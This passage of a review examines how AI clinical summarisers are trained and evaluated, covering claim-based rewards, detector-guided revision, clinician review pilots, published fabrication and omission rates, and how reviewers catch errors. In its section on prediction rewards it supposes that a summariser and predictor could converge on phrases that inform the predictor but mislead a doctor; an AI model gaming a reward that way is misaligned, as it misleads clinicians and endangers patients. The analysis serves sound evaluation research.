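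A more basic problem, also present in VERITAS, is that the same tool supplied both the reward and the main measure of success. No clinician graded the notes, but Jhaveri and colleagues also used GPT-5 to compare the original and trained models' notes on ACI-Bench. GPT-5 chose the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, and counted fewer fabrications and omissions in them. Its choices on factuality were almost evenly split, although the abstract lists factuality among the gains.

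### The same reward on Thai consultations

Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026), in *ASCRIBE*, reused this reward as a comparison for their own method. They trained a small Google model, Gemma-4-E4B, on 300 real outpatient consultations in Thai and tested it on 50 others. Their precision score measures how many of the note's statements the transcript supports. Recall measures how many facts from a stored list the note conveys, and they also report it for important facts alone.

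| Training | Precision | Recall | Recall of important facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 38.4 | 46.6 |
| Reward for word overlap with a reference note | 86.8 | 33.9 | 40.2 |
| Reward for claims | 83.5 | 61.4 | 70.3 |

This is probably the best evidence that the unit of marking matters. With the same model, consultations and training method, rewarding word overlap made the notes less complete, while rewarding claims made them far more complete and precision fell by only about a point. The caveat about the measure applies here too, since Kalavantavanich and colleagues acknowledge that their main measures also serve as rewards. They validated the judges against only one physician, and no physicians tried out the finished notes.

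Precision also depended on how the transcript was made. On a second test set of 44 consultations, the models trained with the claim reward scored 87 to 88 for precision when they worked from transcripts typed by people. With transcripts from speech-recognition software, which is what an AI scribe receives, precision fell to between 65 and 70.

A reward can also use units smaller than claims. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a system trained on an F1 score over medical concepts. Concepts are easier to match than claims, but if a score only checks which concepts appear, a note that the team started apixaban gets the same credit for the drug as a note that the team stopped it.

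All of these experiments start from a single conversation, and a hospital record is harder to turn into a list of claims. In the invented case, a note from day 2 might well contain "continue apixaban". That note would support the claim that the patient takes apixaban, although the claim was out of date by day 3. No single note, however, can establish that a scan result is still outstanding. Before any scoring can begin, a person or a model has to read all forty notes and work out how things stood at discharge, which is already a large part of writing the summary.

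### Learning from corrected drafts

Checking individual claims can also guide corrections. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* describes a method called detection-informed self-refinement. The model first summarises a hospital course for the patient. A detector then marks the words in the summary that the source does not seem to support, and the model revises the marked passages. The cycle repeats until the detector finds nothing more or the number of revisions reaches a fixed limit.

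The researchers tried two detectors. The first, MedCAT, matches the medical terms in the draft and the source to standard vocabularies, so it can flag a condition or drug that appears only in the draft. The second is a language model prompted with the labelling guidelines used for the MedAlign dataset.

Revising in this way takes several extra steps for every summary. To avoid these steps, the researchers also paired each first draft with its revision, marked the revision as preferred, and trained the model on the pairs using direct preference optimisation. The trained model writes its summary in one go, without a detector. Because the correction process produces the pairs, no clinician has to choose between summaries.

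Clinicians who did not know which version they were reading counted the errors. Two of them labelled each summary and then settled their disagreements. These are the totals for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Unsupported | Contradicting the source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
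| Revision with the MedAlign prompt | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Training on pairs from MedCAT | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the errors, probably because the model learned from real discharge instructions, whose writers had used information beyond the hospital course.

The trained version, which used MedCAT as its detector, removed 14 of the 29 errors. The best revision-only version removed 7, but it used a different detector. With MedCAT, revision alone removed only 4, so training removed far more errors than the corrections the model learned from.

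Revision with MedCAT nearly eliminated contradictions but left slightly more unsupported statements than before. Surprisingly, training on the resulting pairs cut unsupported statements from 21 to 7 but left contradictions at 8. The model may have learned to add less in general, which would prevent inventions without helping it copy values correctly. With counts this small, chance could also explain some of the pattern.

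A model that learns to add less could also omit more, and the clinicians did not count omissions. They rated relevance on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 3.23 with prompting to 3.90 after training, so the model probably had not just removed content. Fluency was 4.05 for both, although the best revision-only version reached 4.53. The experiment still has a clear advantage over the Oracle Health one, because the people who counted the errors had no part in the training signal.

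### Correcting without training

Some developers leave the model as it is and correct every draft. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, do this in stages. The system ranks the source's sentences by an internal signal and keeps a fixed share of them. It drafts a summary from what is left, then checks each sentence of the draft in two ways. A prompted model decides whether the source supports the sentence. The system also measures attention, the weight that the model gives to each earlier word as it writes the next one. For each sentence it averages

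(attention on words from the source) / (attention on all words so far),

and a low value suggests that the model was drawing on its own previous words instead of the source. If either check fails, the system rewrites the sentence. It stops when new problems no longer turn up, when the attention score settles or when it reaches a set number of rounds.

The evidence for AgenticSum is weaker than the clinicians' counts supporting detection-informed self-refinement. On a scale from 1 to 5, where lower is better, a judge rated AgenticSum's hallucination on hospital records at 1.88, compared with 2.11 for a plain Llama model. In a survey, 23 people compared draft and corrected summaries of three clinical notes, and between 78% and 91% correctly identified the draft as having more unsupported content. At most eight of the 23 had medical degrees, and the drafts had been chosen because they contained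 unsupported content.

A correction step suits a hospital that cannot train a model, because it can be attached to an existing one. Each correction can also be tailored to the particular draft, which may be why revision with MedCAT fixed contradictions that training did not. But AgenticSum rewrites faulty sentences using only the shortened source. If the first stage discards the sentence about the end of the apixaban, the later stages cannot restore it. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that the system does not address subtle omissions.

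### Rewarding summaries that predict

A completely different reward avoids judges and claims. Hospitals already know what happened to past patients, so a program can test whether a summary helps to predict it. Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026), in *RASPER*, trained a small model to summarise discharge notes for a second model, which predicted whether the patient would return to hospital or which drugs the patient would receive at the next visit. The predictor also used the patient's coded diagnoses, procedures and drugs. The summariser's reward was

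*r* = (average of the five lowest earlier losses for this patient) − (current loss),

where loss measures how wrong the prediction was. The summariser therefore earned more when the predictor beat its own best previous results.

The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that the predictor assigns a higher risk to a patient who was readmitted than to one who was not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On a large set of records from a Boston hospital, AUROC for readmission was 0.691 with the original notes, 0.701 with summaries from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning alone, and 0.725 when the model was also trained with the prediction reward. Results on an older set of intensive care records followed the same pattern. The improvement is modest, but it came from a reward that a program can compute from known answers.

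But those answers are about the patient's future, so they don't show whether the summary is faithful to its source. Living alone might predict the invented patient's return to hospital better than an outstanding scan result does, and the reward would then favour a summary that keeps the living situation and drops the scan result. Changing "a possible lung clot" to "a lung clot" might not affect the prediction, or might even improve it. The predictor also keeps learning alongside the summariser, so the two models could settle on phrases that inform the predictor but mislead a doctor. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues report no measure of fidelity, and they warn that the summaries may leave out relevant information or introduce inaccuracies. The method seems promising for finding out what matters for one particular prediction, but it doesn't give a clinician a reason to trust the text.

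### Two summaries with the same score

The most serious objection to the claim-by-claim view also applied to RioRAG's checklist: F1 counts every claim equally. The faithful hospital course conveys eight of the ten facts in the invented case. Compare it with this version:

> A 71-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, who takes metformin and lives alone, came in with sudden breathlessness and a possible lung clot. The first CT scan was unreadable. The team started apixaban on day 1. Her haemoglobin fell to 9.1 on day 3 and then held steady. She is due at the chest clinic in two weeks.

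It also conveys eight of the ten facts and says nothing false. Both summaries have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so both score

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.89.

But the new version omits the two critical facts, that the team stopped the apixaban after a bleed and that a scan result is outstanding. GRPO would treat both versions as equally good.

The problem also appears outside invented cases. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, took answers to 6,733 general questions and had a model remove or falsify the most important piece of information in each. Removing it barely changed a standard claim-precision score, and falsifying it lowered the score by only 5 to 7%. In medicine, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a test by Ismail and colleagues in which models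 covered most low-stakes items on a clinician-written list but often left out urgent ones, such as the need for emergency care.

The natural reply is to weight the claims. If claim *i* has weight *w*ᵢ,

weighted recall = (sum of *w*ᵢ over the claims conveyed) / (sum of *w*ᵢ over all claims).

If each critical fact has a weight of 5 and every other fact has a weight of 1, the weights add up to 18. The faithful hospital course then gets a weighted recall of 16/18 and an F1 of 0.94, while the dangerous version gets a recall of 8/18 and an F1 of 0.62. Training on this score would now strongly favour the faithful version.

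Weights alone may not be enough for a long record. If the list held 100 ordinary facts and the two critical ones, a summary that left out only the two critical ones would still have a weighted recall of 100/110, or 0.91. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* therefore argues that an omission affecting safety should cap the whole score, so that no amount of minor detail can make up for it. The gate in MedAgent-R1 did much the same for unsupported claims.

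Some evidence suggests that the objection matters less in practice than it could. In the Thai experiment, the claim reward was unweighted, yet recall of important facts rose by 24 points, about as much as recall overall. Kalavantavanich and colleagues then added rewards for listing the facts correctly before writing the note and for labelling how important each one was. These raised precision by 2.3 points but recall of important facts by only 0.2. However, the importance reward applied to the labels, not to what the note kept, so this did not test weighted recall. "Important" also covered every symptom and finding that supported the diagnosis, so a model could do well on that measure and still miss a drug that the patient must not take again.

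Weighting requires someone to judge how much each fact matters before training starts. Wanner and colleagues have a model label claims as vital or less important to the user's query, but a request for a hospital course contains no such query. Clinical teams have written general rules instead. Kalavantavanich and colleagues worked with physicians to define six levels of importance, from facts that affect the diagnosis down to irrelevant ones. Fox and colleagues rate an error as critical if it would plausibly change clinical action, delay or misdirect care, or create a safety risk. They rate an error about living alone one level lower when no immediate action depends on it.

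Rules like these can supply the weights only if different clinicians apply them in the same way. They also have to be written for a particular reader. For the family doctor, the end of apixaban treatment matters more than the unreadable first scan. The chest clinic, which has to decide whether the patient ever had a clot, might want both near the top of the list.

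## The case for relying on clinician review

A clinician can review a draft without anyone weighting its claims in advance. In the invented case, the attending physician treated the bleed herself, so she should see at once that a hospital course that leaves the patient on apixaban is wrong. People who hold the third view think a draft need not be perfect if someone who knows the patient reads it before anyone acts on it. Jonah Feldman, senior author of an early test of GPT-4 at a New York hospital group, took this view in NYU Langone Health's *AI Model Makes Hospital Notes Patient-Friendly* (2024). He said the model left gaps in accuracy and completeness when it worked alone, but did well enough to be "highly effective when combined with physician oversight".

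Supporters can add that most errors in the drafts are minor, and that doctors' own summaries contain errors too. Decent evidence supports both points. There is much less evidence that reviewers catch the serious errors, and the argument depends most on that claim.

### The Stanford pilot

The best evidence that the errors are minor comes from *Physician-reported safety outcomes* (2026), which reports a Stanford test of the MedAgentBrief pipeline on real patients. For ten weeks from August 2025, eleven hospital physicians on one medical unit received new drafts by email every day, which they could use, edit or ignore. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the pipeline wrote a first version from the admission notes and the latest note, revised it against the other notes in date order, then cross-checked it and added citations.

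The pipeline produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges. Physicians used text from the drafts in 219 discharge summaries, or 57%, and gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25 of these, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2. They thought 88 of the 100 had no potential to cause harm even without editing. *MedAgentBrief* reports that for nine of the other twelve, the physicians thought harm unlikely and at worst mild. One draft seemed likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators examined it straight away and decided that it posed no risk.

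These raters were treating the patients, so they were better placed than an outside reader to notice what was missing. But they chose which drafts to rate. They gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used (88 of 219) and on only 7% of those they did not (12 of 165). A physician might not use a draft because she never opened the email, or because the draft was bad. If the second reason was common, the sample leaves out many of the worst drafts. A hundred ratings are also too few to rule out rare drafts that could cause severe harm. If 3% of drafts were that dangerous, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

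The recurring omissions were missing plans for stable chronic conditions, details given too little emphasis, and what the researchers, in a passage TechTarget quotes, call "incomplete conveyance of diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses". The last is similar to hardened uncertainty, because a hospital course that mentions only the leading diagnosis makes that diagnosis seem settled. The researchers say that physicians could identify these omissions in review and that none altered immediate management. This is reassuring about the hospital team, who already know that the diagnosis is open, but less so about the family doctor, who reads the summary two weeks later and knows only what is in it.

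The harm ratings also concern unedited drafts, so they are evidence that the drafts were good but not that review improved them. The pilot's outcomes did not include errors left in the signed summaries, and the counts of 25, 20 and 2 also omit any errors that physicians failed to notice.

### Comparisons with human summaries

A hospital that turns down the drafts still needs discharge summaries, so the fair comparison is with what its doctors would write. Researchers at Stony Brook University compared the two for 60 admissions lasting 7 to 21 days. UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries* reports that physician reviewers preferred the model's summary in 95% of the admissions and found fewer omissions in it. Both kinds of summary contained errors, with no significant difference in how likely or how severe the harm would be, though a study of only 60 admissions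 could easily miss a modest difference. Still, the result deserves some weight because discharge summaries are written for primary care physicians, and Head Topics' *AI Discharge Summaries Improve Accuracy And Clinician Satisfaction At Stony Brook* reports that they assessed both versions alongside hospital doctors.

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 attending physicians read summaries of 100 hospital stays of three to six days without knowing who had written them. They liked the model's summaries as much as the physicians' but found more errors in them. The model's errors were no more harmful on average (1.35, compared with 1.34 for the physicians', on a scale from 0 to 7), but because there were more of them, its summaries scored 0.84 overall for potential harm, compared with 0.36 for the physicians'. Both overall scores are low,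 and newer models may have closed the gap since the analysis in July 2024. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) also found that physicians did better, in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, which compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Reviewers trusted 85.3% of the summaries from a tool built into the hospital's record system and 95.5% of the physicians', and found the tool's less complete.

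In Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues' *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), seven family doctors invented 70 patient records, each covering ten contacts with a practice. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both versions. The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. Raters noted 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's. They thought GPT-4 was less likely to omit something important but much more likely to include unnecessary information. The raters were not told who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly 90% of the time, so any bias for or against GPT-4 could have affected the scores.

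The one error that a rater called a hallucination in that experiment concerned the reason for a change in a patient's metformin dose. A doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose. GPT-4 attributed the increase to worsening control of the diabetes. The higher dose was real and the explanation plausible, but a doctor who believed it would think the patient was getting worse.

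Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, tested the one-sentence summary that opens an emergency physician's note. GPT-4o wrote its sentence from up to seven notes about the patient's last admission. For 99 visits, emergency physicians compared GPT-4o's sentence with the one in the real chart, without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-4o higher for accuracy (4.18 out of 5 against 3.40) and completeness (3.69 against 3.25). They preferred its sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, a difference that could be due to chance.

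The accuracy gap is too large to be chance, but the design probably inflates it. The raters checked both sentences against the notes available to GPT-4o. The physician who wrote the original sentence had also met the patient, so anything she learned only at the bedside would look unsupported. Golchini and colleagues excluded 12 cases in which the physician's sentence gave a different main complaint from the one supplied to the model. This removed the most obvious mismatches, but smaller ones must remain.

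A draft from a good model is probably about as good as a busy doctor's summary, and perhaps better after a long stay. That alone does not make it safe to sign the draft after a quick look. To write a hospital course, a doctor has to go back through the stay and may notice an outstanding scan. If the doctor is given a fluent draft to read instead, that review may never happen.

### Why published error rates differ so much

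Other groups report error rates very different from Stanford's. An early example is *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), which used 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Of 100 GPT-4 summaries, 42% contained a fabrication, 47% left out something relevant, and only 33% were free of error.

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians who tested Epic's overview tool in San Diego in 2024, before its release there. The physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries, complaining of missing information 46 times and of fabricated or erroneous information 5 times. One summary didn't mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had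 summarised.

The worst figures come from a 2026 preprint on an Epic tool at Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues found a verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes written by AI scribes.

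Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) are at the other extreme in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Nearly all of them work at Tortus AI, a London company that makes an AI scribe. Clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences in notes from 18 set-ups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they found fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences.

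| Study | Source | Who counted | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physician-reported safety outcomes* | Notes from a hospital stay | The treating physicians | 2% of summaries | 25% of summaries |
| Williams and colleagues | One emergency note | Two residents per summary | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries |
| Kahl and colleagues | Selected notes from a chart | Physicians, in free comments | 5 comments on 147 summaries | 46 comments on 147 summaries |
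| Asgari and colleagues | Consultations | Clinicians, sentence by sentence | 1.47% of sentences | 3.45% |
| Mount Sinai preprint | Notes from a hospital record | An automatic detector | 11.79% of content units | Not counted |

Much of the spread comes from the unit of counting. If each sentence has a probability *p* of containing a fabrication, and sentences are independent, the chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one is

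1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.0147 and *n* = 30, this is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. Thirty sentences is a realistic length, since Kahl and colleagues mention that Asgari and colleagues' sentences came from 450 notes, or about 29 per note. So the same data could appear in a headline as "1.5%" or "more than a third of notes".

The independence assumption probably makes the second figure too high. A muffled recording or a confusing conversation is likely to produce several fabrications in one note, so fewer notes would be affected. If fabrications always came in pairs, only about 20% of notes would contain any. Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the fabrications significant, meaning they could affect diagnosis or management. If we count only those and assume independence again, about 18% of notes would contain at least one. Doctors sign whole notes, so the rate per note is what matters for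 review, and all of these estimates are far above 1.47%.

The same calculation makes the Mount Sinai result look even worse. Those summaries averaged about 60 units, so a rate of 11.79% means about seven flagged units in a typical summary, and hardly any summary would have none. Some of those flags must be false alarms, but it is hard to say how many. The detector agreed with physicians on 97% of units, but the researchers measured this on only five summaries.

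Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4 notes from which software had removed names and other identifying details, and the model sometimes filled in the gaps. This accounts for 15 of the 48 fabrications they describe, and would not happen with a hospital's own notes. Most of the others concerned plans after discharge, including 11 cases in which the model described a specialist appointment that nobody had arranged.

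In San Diego, Epic's tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) at once, and users complained about limits like this in 27 comments. One physician found that it had summarised just two notes. Newer models accept far more text, but a product may still use only a small part of the record. The Mount Sinai tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

The studies also differ in who reviewed the summaries and how closely. Williams and colleagues had two residents read each summary section by section against a single note of about 800 words. The Stanford physicians filled in a form during a working day, about patients they knew. Kahl and colleagues did not ask for a systematic search, so their 5 and 46 are the complaints physicians happened to write down. Some of the San Diego physicians gave a summary a positive rating while describing a problem with it in the comments.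 The gap between 2% and 42% for fabrications is partly due to progress from one generation of models to another, and probably also to differences in how closely people read.

Similar errors can also get very different results depending on the rules for severity. Williams and colleagues had one senior physician score every GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was only 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or more, which means potential for permanent harm. In one, GPT-4 filled a gap in the note with a likely stroke when the patient had a migraine. Another left out a call for the emergency stroke team, and the third left out an eye pressure measurement.

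This supports the claim that most errors are minor, but whether an error counts as minor also depends on the question reviewers are asked. A physician would have to say that a missing scan result could affect management, but she might still rate it unlikely to cause harm because she is sure she would remember the scan. The Stanford form covered the severity and likelihood of harm, while Asgari and colleagues' definition of a significant fabrication is closer to the question of whether an error could affect management.

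### What reviewers catch

However carefully anyone counts the errors in drafts, the view also needs a detection rate. If drafts contain *e* errors on average and reviewers catch a share *d* of them, the signed versions contain

*e* × (1 − *d*).

To measure *d*, researchers have to compare each draft with the version the clinician signed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the results of a study that did this in a children's emergency department, reported in an October 2026 preprint. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by an open model on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with model drafts.

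Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly (27%). With only 22 errors of each kind, the true detection rates are uncertain, perhaps 60% to 95% and 10% to 50%, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Doctors probably notice an unsupported statement more easily than a wrongly expanded abbreviation because they don't remember doing or saying what the statement describes. A wrong expansion replaces something the doctor does remember. For example, "PE" can mean pulmonary embolism or pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. If a doctor writes "no PE" to mean no pulmonary embolism and the draft reads "no pleural effusion", she will find roughly what she expects at that point when she skims it.

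Twenty of the 44 errors remained in the final records, about one for every three documents. None of the discrepancies in those records was seriously consequential, so the trial also supports the claim that most errors are minor. However, the trial was small and took place in one department, and most children who go home from an emergency department have short, simple records.

The difference between these detection rates would matter a lot for a scribe. With Asgari and colleagues' rate of fabrication and 30 sentences to a note, 36% of notes would contain at least one fabrication if nobody reviewed them. Reviewers who catch 82% of fabrications would reduce that to about 8% of signed notes, while reviewers who catch 27% would reduce it only to about 28%. This calculation combines a detection rate from one setting with an error rate from another, so it only illustrates how much the result depends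 on *d*.

Small and colleagues had residents edit draft hospital courses within a time limit, some written by Epic's early tool and some by physicians. The tool's drafts needed less editing to approach a good standard, and the resulting hospital courses were at least as complete, concise and coherent as the physicians', but they contained more fabrications. This is what one would expect if editors mostly worked on text that reads badly, because a plausible fabrication reads well. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit was artificial, and the residents might have caught more fabrications with more time.

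Doctors outside experiments don't have much time either. During the Stanford pilot, physicians spent a median of 7.8 minutes on each discharge summary, compared with 10.7 minutes before it, though the difference could be due to chance. If they had spent all 7.8 minutes reading the notes in the invented case, they would have had 12 seconds for each. The family doctors in Shemtob and colleagues' experiment needed about seven minutes to read ten contacts. So in practice a reviewer checks a hospital course against her memory and opens the record only when something looks odd.

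How well clinician review works depends on what the clinician remembers. A doctor who signs a scribe's note was at the visit, and if she reads the note the same day, she can probably remember whether she examined the abdomen. An attending physician who has looked after a patient for a week knows the outline of the stay, but a colleague who took over on day 6 may never have heard of a bleed on day 3. A doctor who opens an overview of a long record has usually read none of the record, so a proper review would mean doing the reading that the tool was supposed to save. Kahl and colleagues recommend treating such summaries as a starting point when time is short, with the physician still responsible for verifying them.

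Reviewers could get worse at catching errors as drafts improve. The eleven Stanford physicians handled about 35 discharges each in the ten weeks. If 2% of drafts contain a fabrication, a typical physician would have seen fewer than one in that time. Someone who checks every sentence and almost never finds an error will probably stop checking every sentence. The Stanford researchers, quoted in TechTarget, think the tool's main benefit was "cognitive offloading", and burnout scores did fall. But a draft also spares physicians some of the work of deciding what the summary should contain, and a reviewer who has skipped that work is less likely to notice what is missing.

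Physicians may not be good judges of their own reviewing, either. Nearly a third of those surveyed in the Stanford pilot thought the tool saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, although the median summary had taken less than 11 minutes without it. If their estimates of the time saved were that inaccurate, we should be careful with their estimates of how many errors they missed.

### Links back to the notes

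Showing where each claim came from can make review easier. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, built such summaries for patients with heart failure. They listed what a doctor admitting such a patient needs to know, such as earlier heart procedures and the patient's weight without excess fluid. A model searched the notes for each item, then wrote a summary from what it found. References at the bottom gave the type and date of the source notes.

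Eight physicians each answered 19 questions about eight patients, using only the record for some patients and both the record and the summary for others. They answered 86.7% of the questions correctly in an average of 9.5 minutes with the summary, and 88.1% in 10.3 minutes without it. Neither difference was significant. The physicians said they valued the references, but some found it tedious to scroll down to them and suggested showing the source when the cursor rests on a claim.

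This is mildly good news for summaries, since they did not obviously reduce accuracy. It is weak evidence about references, because the experiment included no summaries without them and did not measure whether they helped anyone catch an error. When the physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions and did not open the rest of the record, so the references could not have helped them on those questions.

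Links help even a diligent reader more with claims that misstate the record than with notes the summary leaves out. In the invented case, a link from "haemoglobin fell to 7.1" to the result from day 3 would expose the error in seconds, and a link from "a lung clot" to the admission note might reveal the missing "possible". In the omission summary, the team starts apixaban on day 1, and the link behind that claim leads to a genuine note from day 1 that records this. No link leads to the missing note from day 3, so a doctor could follow every link, find every claim supported, and sign the summary with more confidence than before.

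Verma and colleagues' list may therefore help more than their references do. If a template for hospital courses has one line for pending results and another for drugs stopped during the stay, a reviewer can question a line left empty. This works only for omissions that somebody foresaw. A list for heart failure was also easier to draw up than one for all hospital patients would be. An automatic omission detector, if one could be made to work, would not need a separate list for each disease.

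The summaries had more trouble with conflicting notes. Physicians judged 62% of them effective at bringing out ambiguous or inconsistent information. In the other 38%, a reviewer would have had to find the disagreement herself.

### When the patient is the only reader

Assistants can also explain a record directly to the patient, without a clinician reading the explanation first. The patient can catch some errors that a doctor might miss. The woman in the invented case knows that she never had an endoscopy, but she is much less likely to know whether her haemoglobin fell to 9.1 or 7.1, or that "a lung clot" should have been "a possible lung clot".

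Feldman's team at NYU Langone Health had GPT-4 rewrite 50 discharge notes for patients, which lowered the average reading level from eleventh grade to sixth. Two physicians gave 54% of the rewritten notes the top rating for accuracy and judged 56% entirely complete. The researchers considered this encouraging because a doctor would not have to change anything in more than half of the notes. The notes that do need changes matter more when patients read them without a doctor's corrections.

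More recent results look better, but a low error rate is less reassuring without a reviewer. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, a model rewrote 60 heart ultrasound reports in plain language, and clinicians found only one fabrication. The model inferred from an isolated abnormality in the heart's electrical conduction that the patient needed a pacemaker. A cardiologist would quickly delete this claim, which might otherwise worry a patient at home for a week before an appointment.

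Models may also be worse at writing about what matters to patients than about diseases. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* compared how well people and models summarised patients' values and concerns from transcribed conversations. People's summaries were more correct, and the models added more material that was not in the transcripts.

Many patients can't follow their records as they stand, which is the reason to accept some risk. Xi (2026), in *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, reports that patients, especially those with limited health literacy, understood their notes better after a model rewrote them in plain language. But in the emergency department trial that Yesil describes, families who received documents drafted by the model understood them no better than families who received the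 usual ones.

Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, studied what happens to uncertainty when language models explain health data in plain language. They simulated 500 days of menstrual tracking data that a watch and an app might collect, with some measurements missing. Three models wrote summaries of each day's data for the user, 4,500 in total, using three prompts: a simple one, one that added rules about staying close to the data and keeping uncertainty, and one that added both the rules and dictionary definitions of medical terms.

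An automatic classifier checked whether the data supported each claim. On average, 24% of claims had no support with the simple prompt, 19% with the rules, and 18% with the rules and definitions. For days with missing or doubtful data, the researchers also measured hardened uncertainty, the share of interpretations stated without a word such as "may" or "likely". This share averaged 30% with the simple prompt, 26% with the rules, and 25% with the rules and definitions.

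That is a small improvement, and readers may not benefit from it. The average number of claims that called for caution rose from 1.2 to 2.7 per summary, so the total number of overconfident statements could have gone up even as their share went down. The measure is also crude, because a model can satisfy it by adding "may" to its sentences, whether or not the doubt is in the right place. And because the data were simulated and covered single days, the percentages are weak evidence of how a model would handle forty notes from a hospital stay.

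The more faithful summaries were also harder to read and used more medical terms. A doctor could tolerate that in a draft and simplify the wording before a patient saw it. Without a doctor's review, patients have to make sense of the harder text themselves. This is most difficult for people with limited health literacy, who, according to Xi, had the most to gain from plain language.

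## Do clinicians agree on what a faithful summary contains?

A claim-based score depends on judging whether the source supports a statement and whether a fact is important enough to include. A checker with the notes can usually tell whether a statement is supported, but which facts are important enough depends on the reader.

Suppose the woman in the invented case also needs a hernia repair, and the surgeon wants a summary before setting a date:

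> The patient is a 71-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who takes metformin. A possible lung clot has been neither confirmed nor ruled out. She had a second scan on day 6, and the result is pending. She had a stomach bleed on day 3 while taking apixaban, which the team then stopped. Her haemoglobin fell to 9.1 and has held steady.

A version for her family doctor might read:

> The team stopped this patient's apixaban on day 3 because of a stomach bleed. She had been taking it for a possible lung clot, which has not been confirmed or ruled out. The result of a second scan, from day 6, is still pending. She still takes metformin, lives alone and is due at the chest clinic in two weeks.

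The notes support every statement in both versions, and both include the two critical facts. The surgeon can do without the clinic appointment, and the family doctor can probably do without the exact haemoglobin. However, the evidence does not clearly show that clinicians generally agree about critical facts and differ only over the rest.

### An audit of clinicians' own notes

To test whether judges notice omissions, Fox and colleagues needed notes with nothing important missing. Two public collections of consultations with clinician-written reference notes seemed suitable. PriMock57 contains British primary care consultations between clinicians and actors, and ACI-Bench contains simulated American consultations.

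Fox and colleagues first had a model compare each reference note with its transcript and told it not to penalise fair paraphrase. In all 53 PriMock57 notes and all 45 ACI-Bench notes, the model found at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how someone understands or manages the patient.

| Material discrepancies | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 310 | 185 |
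| Error | 139 | 57 |
| Unsupported statement | 60 | 42 |
| Hardened uncertainty | 57 | 36 |
| Average per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |

The 100% result probably reflects strict auditing as well as imperfect notes. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a single model audited the notes to a strict standard, and that PriMock57's notes are terse by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. They put more weight on the number of discrepancies than on the 100%. A physician on the team reviewed eight of the repaired notes and agreed each time that the model had found and fixed a real defect, but the sample was small and the physician could see the model's verdict.

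The auditor's standard for a complete note may also be stricter than a doctor's. Fox and colleagues wrote some consultations themselves, each with a list of the facts that a good note must contain. When a model made lists from the same transcripts, it included 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed, but its lists averaged 42.4 facts, compared with 24.1 for the human lists. The extra facts included 13 that belonged in the notes but that the people had missed. A second pass, which separated core facts from background, brought the model's lists much closer to the human length.

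A shorter list would not explain the whole result. In PriMock57, 256 of the 566 material discrepancies concerned something that the note did contain, or about five per note. In ACI-Bench, 135 of 320 did, or about three per note. Some of these may be reasonable inferences by the doctor, but wrong doses and uncertain statements recorded without their hedges are errors regardless of what a clinician prefers.

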